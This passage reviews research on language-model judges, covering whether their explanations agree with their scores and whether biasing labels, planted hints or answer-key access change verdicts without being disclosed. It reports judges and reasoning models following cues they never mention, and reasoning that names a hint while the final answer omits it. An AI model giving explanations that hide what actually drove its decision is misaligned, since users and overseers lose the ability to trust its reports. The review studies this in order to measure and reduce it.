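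Chiang and Lee advised researchers to always ask ChatGPT for either an explanation after the rating or an analysis before it, and found neither order significantly better. Ratings from both prompts also correlated better with human ratings than score-only ratings did when Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature or added a persona to the instructions. But they compared only the ratings with human opinion, so their correlations don't show whether the explanations fitted the ratings.

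Later experiments do not support the advice as a general rule. Most of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested became less consistent when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a judge with 32 billion parameters agreed more with people when it gave the score before the explanation. That order also reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to about 10, because the researchers did not need the text after the score.

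The largest comparison, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 judges on pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. For each pair, people had chosen the better answer or declared a tie on five qualities: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The study measured agreement with these choices by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts. Asking for an explanation before each verdict raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five qualities in one reply, but lowered it by 1.5 when they assessed each quality in a separate request. The gain came mainly from the three weakest judges, which also gave readable verdicts more often, while six of the other nine did worse.

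The order of the reasons and the score can also change how harshly a judge scores. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had four OpenAI models score 25 sets of AI-written dialogues that contained faults such as repetition and contradictions. Average scores were generally higher when the reasons came first. A researcher who switches to that order halfway through an evaluation might therefore mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the texts.

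### Agreement under different orders and scales

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often explanations supported verdicts. Two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, answered open questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a list of criteria, such as whether the answer mentioned a drug's side effects. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. In the standard version, a judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a verdict of true or false on whether the answer met the criterion. The study covered eight settings, one for each combination of answering model, judge and subject.

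A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and checked whether the critique logically supported the verdict. For "true", the critique had to support every part of the criterion. For "false", it had to identify at least one part that the answer missed or got wrong. The model also rejected critiques too vague to justify either verdict.

In seven of the eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. If order made no difference and the settings were independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. But the settings were not independent because they involved only two judges, so the result is only suggestive. It also may not apply to much larger models.

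Another comparison, always with the critique first, set true-or-false verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10 of how well an answer met each criterion. Critiques agreed better with the true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. The auditor's instructions allowed small differences in how a judge turned partial success into a number, so a demand for exactness doesn't explain the lower agreement with ratings. But a critique unrelated to the verdict would still match about half of a balanced set of true-or-false verdicts by chance, and far fewer ratings on a scale with 11 values.

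Zhang and colleagues also had the judges repeat each judgment five times. Verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable, as expected, since there is no earlier text in which two runs can diverge. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours ratings because it counts a move from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement and a switch from true to false as no agreement.

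Putting the verdict first affected accuracy less consistently. It was the most accurate of the three formats in five of eight settings, judged against the majority verdict of three stronger models. It made the judges more lenient than writing the critique first did, so they recognised more of the criteria an answer met but missed more of its failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. When they used the judges' verdicts to train the models that wrote the answers, the verdict-first format produced the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest with the weaker judge.

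Agreement between critique and verdict can also fall when a judge assesses every criterion in a single reply. It fell substantially for Qwen2.5-3B, while the changes for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed.

### Why a text written to fit a score agrees with it

Once a judge has written "true", the most natural continuation is a list of reasons for it, because explanations in the model's training data usually support the claims they follow. A critique written before the verdict has no fixed conclusion to support, so it can describe both strengths and weaknesses. The judge then has to reduce all of it to one word or number.

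A judge may be equally likely to give a story a 3 or a 4. If it gives the score first, half of the runs return a 3 followed by complaints about the plot, and the other half return a 4 followed by praise for the dialogue, so every explanation agrees with its score. If it gives the explanation first, it may mention both the weak plot and the good dialogue, and an auditor who thinks this describes a 4 will object to the half of the scores that are 3s. But only the balanced explanation shows the reader that the decision was close.

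When a judge gives its score before its explanation, high agreement between the two is easy to achieve and shows only that the judge can defend a verdict. A judge that can defend either verdict equally well will show perfect agreement. Agreement is more informative when the explanation comes first, because a mismatch then suggests that the score depends on something the explanation leaves out. Teachers who decide on a mark before writing their comments face the same problem, since they can usually find remarks to fit the mark.

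Using one model to audit another adds uncertainty. The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as one of the judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and was one of the three models whose majority verdict served as the correct answer. If models from a family share a fault, such as accepting a vague phrase as a reason, the auditor will miss it. The auditor also read each critique with the verdict beside it, which may have made the critique seem to support the verdict more than it did. In a stricter test, a reader infers the verdict from the explanation alone.

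### What people find when they read the explanations

Mikhailov and colleagues ran this test with people. In English, Norwegian and Urdu, two annotators per language read explanations without seeing the question, the two answers or the verdict, and identified which answer each explanation favoured. Judges wrote 390 of the explanations, and people wrote the other 75 for their own choices. Both annotators gave a reading for 135 of the judges' explanations, and they agreed on 92% of these.

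Annotators recovered the writer's choice from 99% of the human explanations. When a judge's verdict conflicted with the human choice, annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human choice from only 2%. Most of the other 11% were too unclear to tell. The judges wrote all these explanations before giving their verdicts, so they usually reach the conclusion they have argued for, even when people disagree with it.

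Checking whether an explanation supports its verdict is therefore a poor way to find wrong verdicts. Discarding every verdict that its explanation failed to support would have caught at most 13% of the ones that conflicted with people's choices. A verdict counts as wrong here if it differed from one person's choice, which one other person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. The human explanations had also been proofread and reviewed, so 99% is a high standard for comparison.

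Some agreement comes from sentences such as "Answer A is better", which state the verdict without a reason. Mikhailov and colleagues hid such phrases and had a program infer the verdict from the remaining text. When the judge's verdict conflicted with people's choice, the program still inferred the judge's verdict 59.0% of the time and the human choice 22.5% of the time, so the reasons themselves mostly supported the judge's verdict.

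This program was less reliable than people. Given the same explanations of wrong verdicts, with nothing hidden, it correctly identified the judge's verdict 70% of the time, compared with 87% for the annotators. It therefore reported more than twice as many mismatches as people did. Because of these errors, the program's figures for all verdicts probably understate agreement. They ranged from 60.1% for a small Llama model to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people's own explanations scored 82.7% on the same measure.

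The one difference the program found was that explanations of right verdicts covered an estimated 36–39% of the points in the human explanation, while explanations of wrong verdicts covered only 21–23%. Mikhailov and colleagues did not check this estimate against human opinion. If the estimate is roughly correct, comparing a judge's reasons with a person's reveals more than checking whether they agree with the judge's own verdict.

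Readers are much more critical when they can see the text that the judge scored. Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, had GPT-4o-mini mark students' answers to statistics questions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explain each mark. Annotators then decided whether the explanation reasonably justified the mark, given the student's answer and the marking guide, and whether the explanation relied more on things like clarity and style than on the guide. The table shows the results for two collections of answers, with 50 explanations in each group.

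| Collection and mark | Explanation justified the mark | Explanation favoured clarity or style |
|---|---|---|
| ISTUDIO, same mark as people | 96% | 26% |
| ISTUDIO, different mark | 42% | 46% |
| CLASSIFIES, same mark as people | 76% | 38% |
| CLASSIFIES, different mark | 16% | 76% |

Wei and colleagues' annotators found explanations of wrong marks convincing in 42% or 16% of cases, while Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators could recover a wrong verdict from 87% of explanations. The tasks and judges differed, and so did what the annotators checked. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators checked only whether the explanation agreed with the verdict, while Wei and colleagues' also checked it against the facts. For example, a judge may mark an answer "correct" and explain that the student identified the right statistical method. That explanation agrees with the mark, but a reader who has the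 student's answer can see that the student did not identify the right method.

Some of the gap between the rows comes from how the comparison was set up. Annotators asked to choose between the two marks preferred the human one in 76% of the disagreements for ISTUDIO and 90% for CLASSIFIES, and it is hard to justify a mark well when the guide doesn't support it. The groups also differed in content, because all the explanations in the matching groups were for partially correct answers.

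How a study selects explanations can hide mismatches between them and the scores. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) asked crowd workers whether explanations justified ratings of how people in online posts viewed their situations. It mixed in explanations written by people, which allows a fair comparison. But it included a model's explanation only if the rating was nearly correct, so the results don't cover explanations of the models' worst ratings.

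### Tone and marking guides

Wei and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to value students' understanding above the precision of their expression. Its explanations often focused on expression anyway, especially where its mark differed from the human one. This focus may be why the marks differed. Or something else may have determined the mark, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about clarity because almost any answer could be clearer. The annotations are not enough to tell which happened.

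Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, tested whether harsher feedback went with lower scores. They had ChatGPT and Llama grade school essays, then measured the tone of the feedback with sentiment analysis, which classifies wording as positive or negative. This is easy to do for thousands of essays, but tone is a rough guide to whether feedback agrees with a score. A considerate teacher writes kindly about a weak essay, and a chatbot trained to be polite may do so too, so a mild comment beside a low mark may not be a sign of disagreement. Tone also can't show whether a harsh comment that fits the mark criticises the right thing.

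Kundu and Barbosa also compared scores with features of the essays, which tests the use of a marking guide more directly. Both models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to lower their scores for them. The human graders gave higher marks to longer essays with more linking words, regardless of such mistakes, although the marking guides mention spelling and grammar. Kundu and Barbosa infer that people often overlook parts of the guide. A comment that spelling affected the score may be more accurate when it comes from a model than from a person, even though researchers judge the model by the person's score. Both models' scores correlated poorly with the human scores.

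### Errors planted in the answers

Researchers can add a fault to a good answer, then check whether the score falls and whether the explanation mentions the fault. Because they already know what is wrong with the answer, they can avoid arguments about which score is right.

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in 1,884 answers by GPT-4-Turbo and rewrote another 516 without making them worse. The errors included misspellings, false facts, broken instructions and faulty calculations, and people checked that each error deserved a lower score. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, gave the altered answer the same score as the original.

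| What GPT-4-Turbo returned | Errors in long texts | Factual errors | Broken instructions | Reasoning errors | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Score and explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |

The judge should have changed its score in the first four columns and kept it in the last. Asking for an explanation seems to help with three of the four kinds of error. But the share of harmless rewrites that changed the score also rose, from 17% to 29%. This rise is almost as large as the improvement on the errors, so the explanations may have done more to make the scores less stable than to help the judge notice faults.

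Doddapaneni and colleagues also examined the explanations in cases where the score hadn't changed. They used another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to check whether each explanation mentioned any mistake. Some did, so in those cases the judge had identified a fault but either left it out of the score or rated it too minor to count. But a large share of the errors showed up in neither the score nor the explanation. Reading every explanation would have caught only slightly more errors than looking at the scores alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak model even then, and it may have missed some brief mentions.

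The same mismatch occurs with genuine mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with experts who graded real students' mathematics. In two of its example cases, the judge named the student's key error and still awarded too many points. The experts enforced each step that the marking guide required, while the judge tended to be generous if the solution looked sensible or reached the right answer. *RealMath-Eval* concludes that judges have more trouble deciding how many points to deduct for errors than detecting them. A teacher can still use such an explanation to correct the mark.

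A judge can also make the right choice without naming the fault. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of short answers that differed by one planted flaw: an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges picked the better answer and gave a brief reason. A judge could be right half the time by guessing, or could choose the better answer for its style, so the researchers checked whether the explanation of a correct verdict identified the flaw or a relevant point of comparison.

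On 245 difficult pairs, the share of correct verdicts with such an explanation ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% confidence interval 11% to 78%) to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (75% to 100%). Intervals this wide suggest that each figure is based on only about ten explanations, which is too few to rank the seven judges. Still, some correct verdicts came with a reason that missed the point.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided which explanations passed. On 120 explanations, it agreed with a human annotator 91.7% of the time. It never accepted an explanation that the annotator rejected, but it rejected 12.8% of those the annotator accepted, mostly ones about missing qualifications. The true shares of passing explanations may therefore be somewhat higher. The annotator could see Claude's decisions, which probably increased their agreement. GPT-4o agreed with the annotator on 85.8% of the same explanations.

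Li and colleagues also multiplied each judge's accuracy by its share of adequate explanations to estimate how often both the verdict and the reason were right. When the verdict was correct, GPT-4o-mini's explanation was adequate 75% of the time, compared with 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on only about 27% of the difficult pairs, which were those that at least one judge had got wrong. By this estimate, it gave the right verdict for an adequate reason about 20% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

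## Whether the explanation names what caused the score

A judge can give the right verdict and an adequate reason for it even if that reason did not affect the verdict. To find out whether the reason affected the verdict, a researcher has to change something the judge receives and see whether the score and explanation change too.

### Why faithfulness needs an experiment

Suppose a judge prefers summary A, which is labeled as an expert's work, and writes that A is more complete than summary B. To test whether the label mattered, the researcher moves it to B, leaves both summaries unchanged, and runs the judge again. If the judge now prefers B, the verdict depended on the label, and an explanation that mentions only completeness leaves out a cause.

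This test works only if the judge would otherwise have repeated its verdict. If the judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts whether or not the researcher moves the labels, the labels have no visible effect. Greedy decoding on batch-invariant software removes the variation between identical runs. But a close verdict can still flip after any change to the prompt, so the researcher also needs a control, such as a meaningless label of the same length.

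The experiment tests only the causes that someone thought to vary. A judge that ignores labels may still favour long summaries without mentioning length.

### Five judges and misleading labels

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran this kind of experiment with a new collection of 1,000 summaries of texts on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. As judges, they used five small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which they ran at temperature zero on their own computers.

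The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that copies out important sentences. When the judges compared real summaries of these two kinds, they chose the language model's at least 97% of the time, probably because it was better. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of quality, Tapwal and colleagues used pairs in which one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

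| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| No labels | The two summaries alone |
| "True" labels | Summary 1 attributed to a language model, summary 2 to a traditional program |
| Swapped labels | The same labels the other way round |
| Placebo labels | Credible badges with no information about quality |
| Late correction | Swapped labels, then the "true" ones after the verdict |

For the paraphrases, even the "true" labels were false for summary 2. The next table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 when the prompt asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation. The judges declared no ties.

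| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels to the same texts changed the verdicts greatly, but the content of the labels mattered much less. If the judges had favoured whichever summary had the language-model label, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but all five moved towards summary 1. The effect of the labels' content is the difference between the "true" and swapped columns, which is 200 verdicts for Gemma, 100 for Llama and none for the other three.

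Tapwal and colleagues summarise these shifts with a measure of how far the verdicts followed the label:

label-directed share = L / (L + O + T)

Here L is the increase in verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary and T is the increase in ties, all compared with the condition without labels. A decrease counts as zero. The share was 1.00 for every judge with "true" labels and about 0 with swapped ones. Judges would produce these figures if they always followed correct labels and ignored wrong ones, but also if they moved towards summary 1 whenever they saw any label. The researchers randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled a simple preference for the first position, so the cause of the movement is unclear.

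The late correction has a similar problem. After being told that the labels had been the wrong way round, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts. Mistral changed 76%, even though it had chosen summary 1 every time when it saw only one set of labels, whichever set that was. Its reversals therefore can't come from a preference for one label. Being told of a mistake may be enough to make a judge change its answer. The researchers could test this by "correcting" the labels to what they already were.

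### Whether the explanations changed

To study explanations separately from verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues looked at pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured the distance between the two explanations as

δ = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so δ runs from 0 to 1. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

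These values are hard to believe. By the formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.50, and 0.81 means −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be fairly similar, even if every sentence differs. In the same study, distances after changes to the summaries' style were only 0.08 to 0.28. The label figures may come from a different formula or a mistake, so they are poor evidence of how much the explanations changed.

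A second measure compared each explanation with descriptions of the two labels. An explanation scored 1 if it was closer to the description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to the other. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35 and the other three models between 0 and 0.10. On this measure, an average near 0 means that almost every explanation was closer to the other label's description, but Tapwal and colleagues treat the low averages as a sign of little influence. Scoring explanations written without labels in the same way would have provided a baseline.

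### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also tested two structured prompts. One told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, told the judge to write notes on these four criteria and support each with a passage from the texts. The judge then had to score the summaries from the notes alone and derive its verdict from the scores.

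With the criteria prompt, the judges declared ties on 71% to 84% of the pairs when the summaries had no labels, but on 7% to 24% when they had labels of any kind. Again, swapping the labels made little difference. Gemma chose summary 1 on 680 pairs with "true" labels and on 683 with swapped labels.

With the evidence-first prompt, the judges declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs in every condition. No judge's number of ties changed by more than 14 in 1,000 when labels appeared. After the late correction, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

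This is a large improvement in stability, and ties were the right answer for most of these pairs. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly stable, and it would be useless, so the evidence-first prompt also needs a test on pairs where one summary is clearly better, to check that it still picks that one.

Tapwal and colleagues came somewhat closer to such a test by altering the style of one summary, either padding it with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone. With the direct prompt, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards the altered summary. With the criteria prompt, this rose to 8% to 14%, perhaps because judges can mistake padding for completeness and confidence for fluency. With the evidence-first prompt, at most 2% of verdicts moved.

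A judge can write notes before scoring without the notes causing the score. The labels appear next to the summaries in the prompt, so they can influence which passages the judge picks, and they are still in the input when it scores. A stricter version would give the notes to a second judge without the labels or summaries. The score could then depend only on the notes, though the labels might still have influenced the notes.

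### An explanation that changes can be accurate

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant labels change neither its verdicts nor the measurable features of its explanations. They use cue-invariance as a practical substitute for faithfulness. The requirement is sensible for verdicts, since an uninformative label should not affect a fair judge's decision, but it can penalise accurate explanations.

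Imagine a judge that prefers whichever summary has an expert's name on it and writes, "I chose this one because an expert wrote it." When the researcher moves the name, both the verdict and the explanation change, so the judge fails both parts of the test. Yet its explanation is faithful. Another judge with the same bias might write "this one is more complete" every time. Its explanations hardly change, and they are false. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the label did to the verdict:

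| | Explanation credits the label | Explanation does not mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed the verdict | Faithful account of a biased verdict | Unfaithful by omission |
| Label had no effect | Unfaithful, because it names a false cause | May be faithful |

The formal definition of faithfulness in *Faithful or Fabricated?* has a different weakness. It requires that

P(r | X, e) = P(r | X)

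where r is the verdict, X is the relevant evidence in the texts and e is the explanation. In words, once someone knows the evidence, reading the explanation should not change their estimate of the verdict. Suppose a judge prefers A in 60% of runs and always reports its reasons accurately. A reader who sees "A covers more of the article" can be almost certain that the verdict was A, so the left side is close to 1 while the right side is 0.6. The accurate explanation fails. If the judge uses greedy decoding and ignores labels, the evidence already determines the verdict. Both sides are then equal whatever the explanation contains, including an invented reason.

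### Whether judges mention the labels that sway them

A more direct approach is to find labels that change verdicts and count how often the explanations mention them. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and 100 of short stories. They added labels to the prompt which claimed, for example, that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as the newer one and 42% when it was labelled as the older. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

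In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for stories with two kinds of label. A shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first story when the two labels were swapped.

| Judge | Shift towards "new" | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" | Explanations mentioning education |
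|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 74 points means that Qwen's verdict depended on the education labels for at least 74 of the 100 pairs. Even if Qwen mentioned education only on those pairs, it did so for fewer than a fifth of them.

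Gemma's and Qwen's explanations mentioned the labels much more often for factual answers. The dates appeared in 46% and 57% of them and education in 58% and 76%, while the other four judges' explanations mentioned either label in 7% of cases or fewer. Gemma's choices still shifted by 37 points and Qwen's by 32, so mentioning the dates did not remove the bias.

The opposite mismatch appeared with ethnicity. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their explanations of factual verdicts, but their choices shifted by only 0 and −3 points. In some of these explanations, the models may have cited the label as a reason when it had no effect on their choices. However, a judge can mention a label to dismiss it, and reversals in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving a shift near zero.

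Some of the labels were relevant. An answer from 1950 to a scientific question may be out of date, and a reader who can't check the facts has some reason to trust an expert. A judge that relies on such information is not necessarily wrong, but its explanation should still mention it. Relying on it is much harder to defend when judging stories.

The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the choices. Several of these judges are also older models. Newer ones usually reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to mention a label before it affects the verdict.

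### Hints in exam questions

Most research on whether written reasoning is faithful uses exam questions, because a researcher can plant a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers followed these features, but their reasoning did not mention them.

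Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason through multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

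The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not help. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning they had written.

A researcher could test a judge the same way by deleting the complaint about the ending from its critique and asking for the score again. If the score rises, the complaint mattered. If it doesn't, the complaint may still explain the score accurately, because the judge can read the story itself and notice the ending again. Lanham and colleagues note more generally that reasoning written after a conclusion is already inevitable can still describe it correctly.

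More recent experiments measure a disclosure rate, how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint when the hint has changed the answer. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the text changed the answer to the wrong one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning in these cases depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase and passed the rest to three other models.

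| Source of the suggested answer | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, phrases and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The key of the grading program | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. A model can mention the professor, appear to work out the answer independently and still choose the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, while Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to count only reasoning that relied on the hint. Young did not check either method against human labels.

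By Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of parameters had little to do with its rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and updates to the hosted model may explain the difference. Judges may disclose their biases less often than these rates suggest, because a bias towards, say, long texts comes with no explicit sentence to quote.

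Poor repeatability can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is. Young ran each question once without a hint and treated any switch to the hinted answer as the hint's effect. But answers from hosted models can change between runs even at temperature zero, and some will switch to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the reasoning to disclose. The problem is greatest for weak hints. When the hint was a supposed earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) switched to the hinted option. If 3% would have switched to that option anyway, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650. Running every question several times without a hint would show how common such switches are.

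### Reasoning that users may not see

A model that reasons before answering can mention a hint in its reasoning but omit it from its answer. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

Someone who reads only a judge's brief explanation could miss an influence stated explicitly in its reasoning, so researchers should save the reasoning where the provider makes it available. But a keyword match is weak evidence that the judge disclosed an influence, because a model may repeat the prompt's wording without relying on it.

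A model's statement about itself can also be informative without guiding what it does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but it made the choice that confidence implied on only 19% of the questions. Across the models, abstaining whenever the stated confidence was too low would have improved the results, so the confidence was informative even though the models' decisions did not reflect it. A judge that reports being unsure may likewise give a verdict that doesn't take its doubt into account.

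### People's accounts of their own reasons

Human raters may not know what caused their scores either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for their reasons, people may look for a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but often wrong otherwise.

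One of the experiments they review, by Bem and McConnell (1970), asked people to write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the new opinion all along. They did not notice that their opinion had changed, so they could hardly have explained why it did.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, which is closer to judging, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but did not give its position as a reason. Language-model judges do much the same when they favour an answer because of its position but praise its clarity. The theory may fit these judges well, because a model trained on people's explanations has learned which reasons people usually give for liking a story.

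Critics have objected to both the evidence and its interpretation. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively. They also argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the stockings one by one and thought the last pair felt softest, without knowing that its position made it seem so.

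Choice-blindness experiments ask people to explain a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they were handed. This shows that people can give reasons for a choice they never made. It does not show that they invent their reasons for real choices, since some may have forgotten the face they picked or been reluctant to contradict the experimenter. A researcher could run the same test on a language model judge by replacing its score before asking for an explanation.

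Researchers who want to know how people mark essays often ask them to think aloud as they read. This avoids some of the forgetting and invention that occur when people describe their thoughts afterwards. But talking may change how a marker reads, and markers can report only the thoughts they notice. If a marker comments on grammar before giving a mark, the grammar may have lowered the mark, but the comment doesn't prove that it did. The same is true of a critique that a language model writes before giving a score.

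People and model judges can both give false reasons, but a model judge is easier to test. In the stocking experiment, the uneven choices show that position affected some shoppers, but not which ones. A shopper who repeated the comparison with the stockings rearranged would remember the first attempt. A fixed judge has no memory of the first run, so a researcher can rerun it on the same pair in the other order and find out whether that verdict depended on position. To compare how often people and judges omit a cause, a researcher would have to give both the same texts with the same labels.

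### Repairing the fault and scoring again

The same method can test whether the fault that an explanation names caused the score. If a judge gives a story a 3 and blames the ending, a writer can rewrite only the ending and have the judge score the story again. This reverses the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, who planted errors in good answers. The test requires the same judge both times, because a new model version could change the score by itself.

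Suppose 20 runs on the original story average 3.0 and 20 runs on the repaired one average 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.62 in each set. The standard error of the difference is

0.62 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.20

The improvement is therefore about one standard error. A 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so the repair may have helped or done nothing. Detecting a true improvement of 0.2 four times out of five would take about 150 runs of each version.

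The 20 runs on the original must be new. If the writer picked this story because a single run gave it an unusually low score, the next score would probably be higher even without a repair.

If the average had risen to 3.8, the change would be four standard errors and almost certainly real. It would show that the rewrite raised this judge's score, but not that the fault in the ending had lowered it, because the new ending might also be longer or better phrased. The writer can test this with a control version whose ending is as long and polished as the new one but keeps the fault. If the repaired version scores clearly higher than the control, the fault probably lowered the score. Other faults may still have lowered it more, and human readers may not prefer the new ending.

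An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The repair may have failed, which a person can check by reading both endings without knowing which is new. Or another fault may have been enough to keep the score down. If a judge gives a 3 to any story with a weak plot or a weak ending, and a story has both, repairing only the ending won't change the score, even though the judge was right to name it. To detect this, the writer would have to repair each fault separately and then both together.

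The explanations should change as well. If the judge blames the ending in 14 of the 20 original explanations and still does in 13 after a successful repair, the complaint probably depends little on what the ending contains. The judge may make the same criticism of most stories.

One story reveals little about a judge's explanations in general. With 50 stories and 20 runs of each version, random draws would give the average change a standard error of about 0.03 points, though the effect of a repair would also vary from story to story. The same experiment with people needs a separate group for each version. If teachers' ratings of a story had a standard deviation of one point, each group would need 50 teachers to match the judge's standard error of 0.20 points from 20 runs per version.
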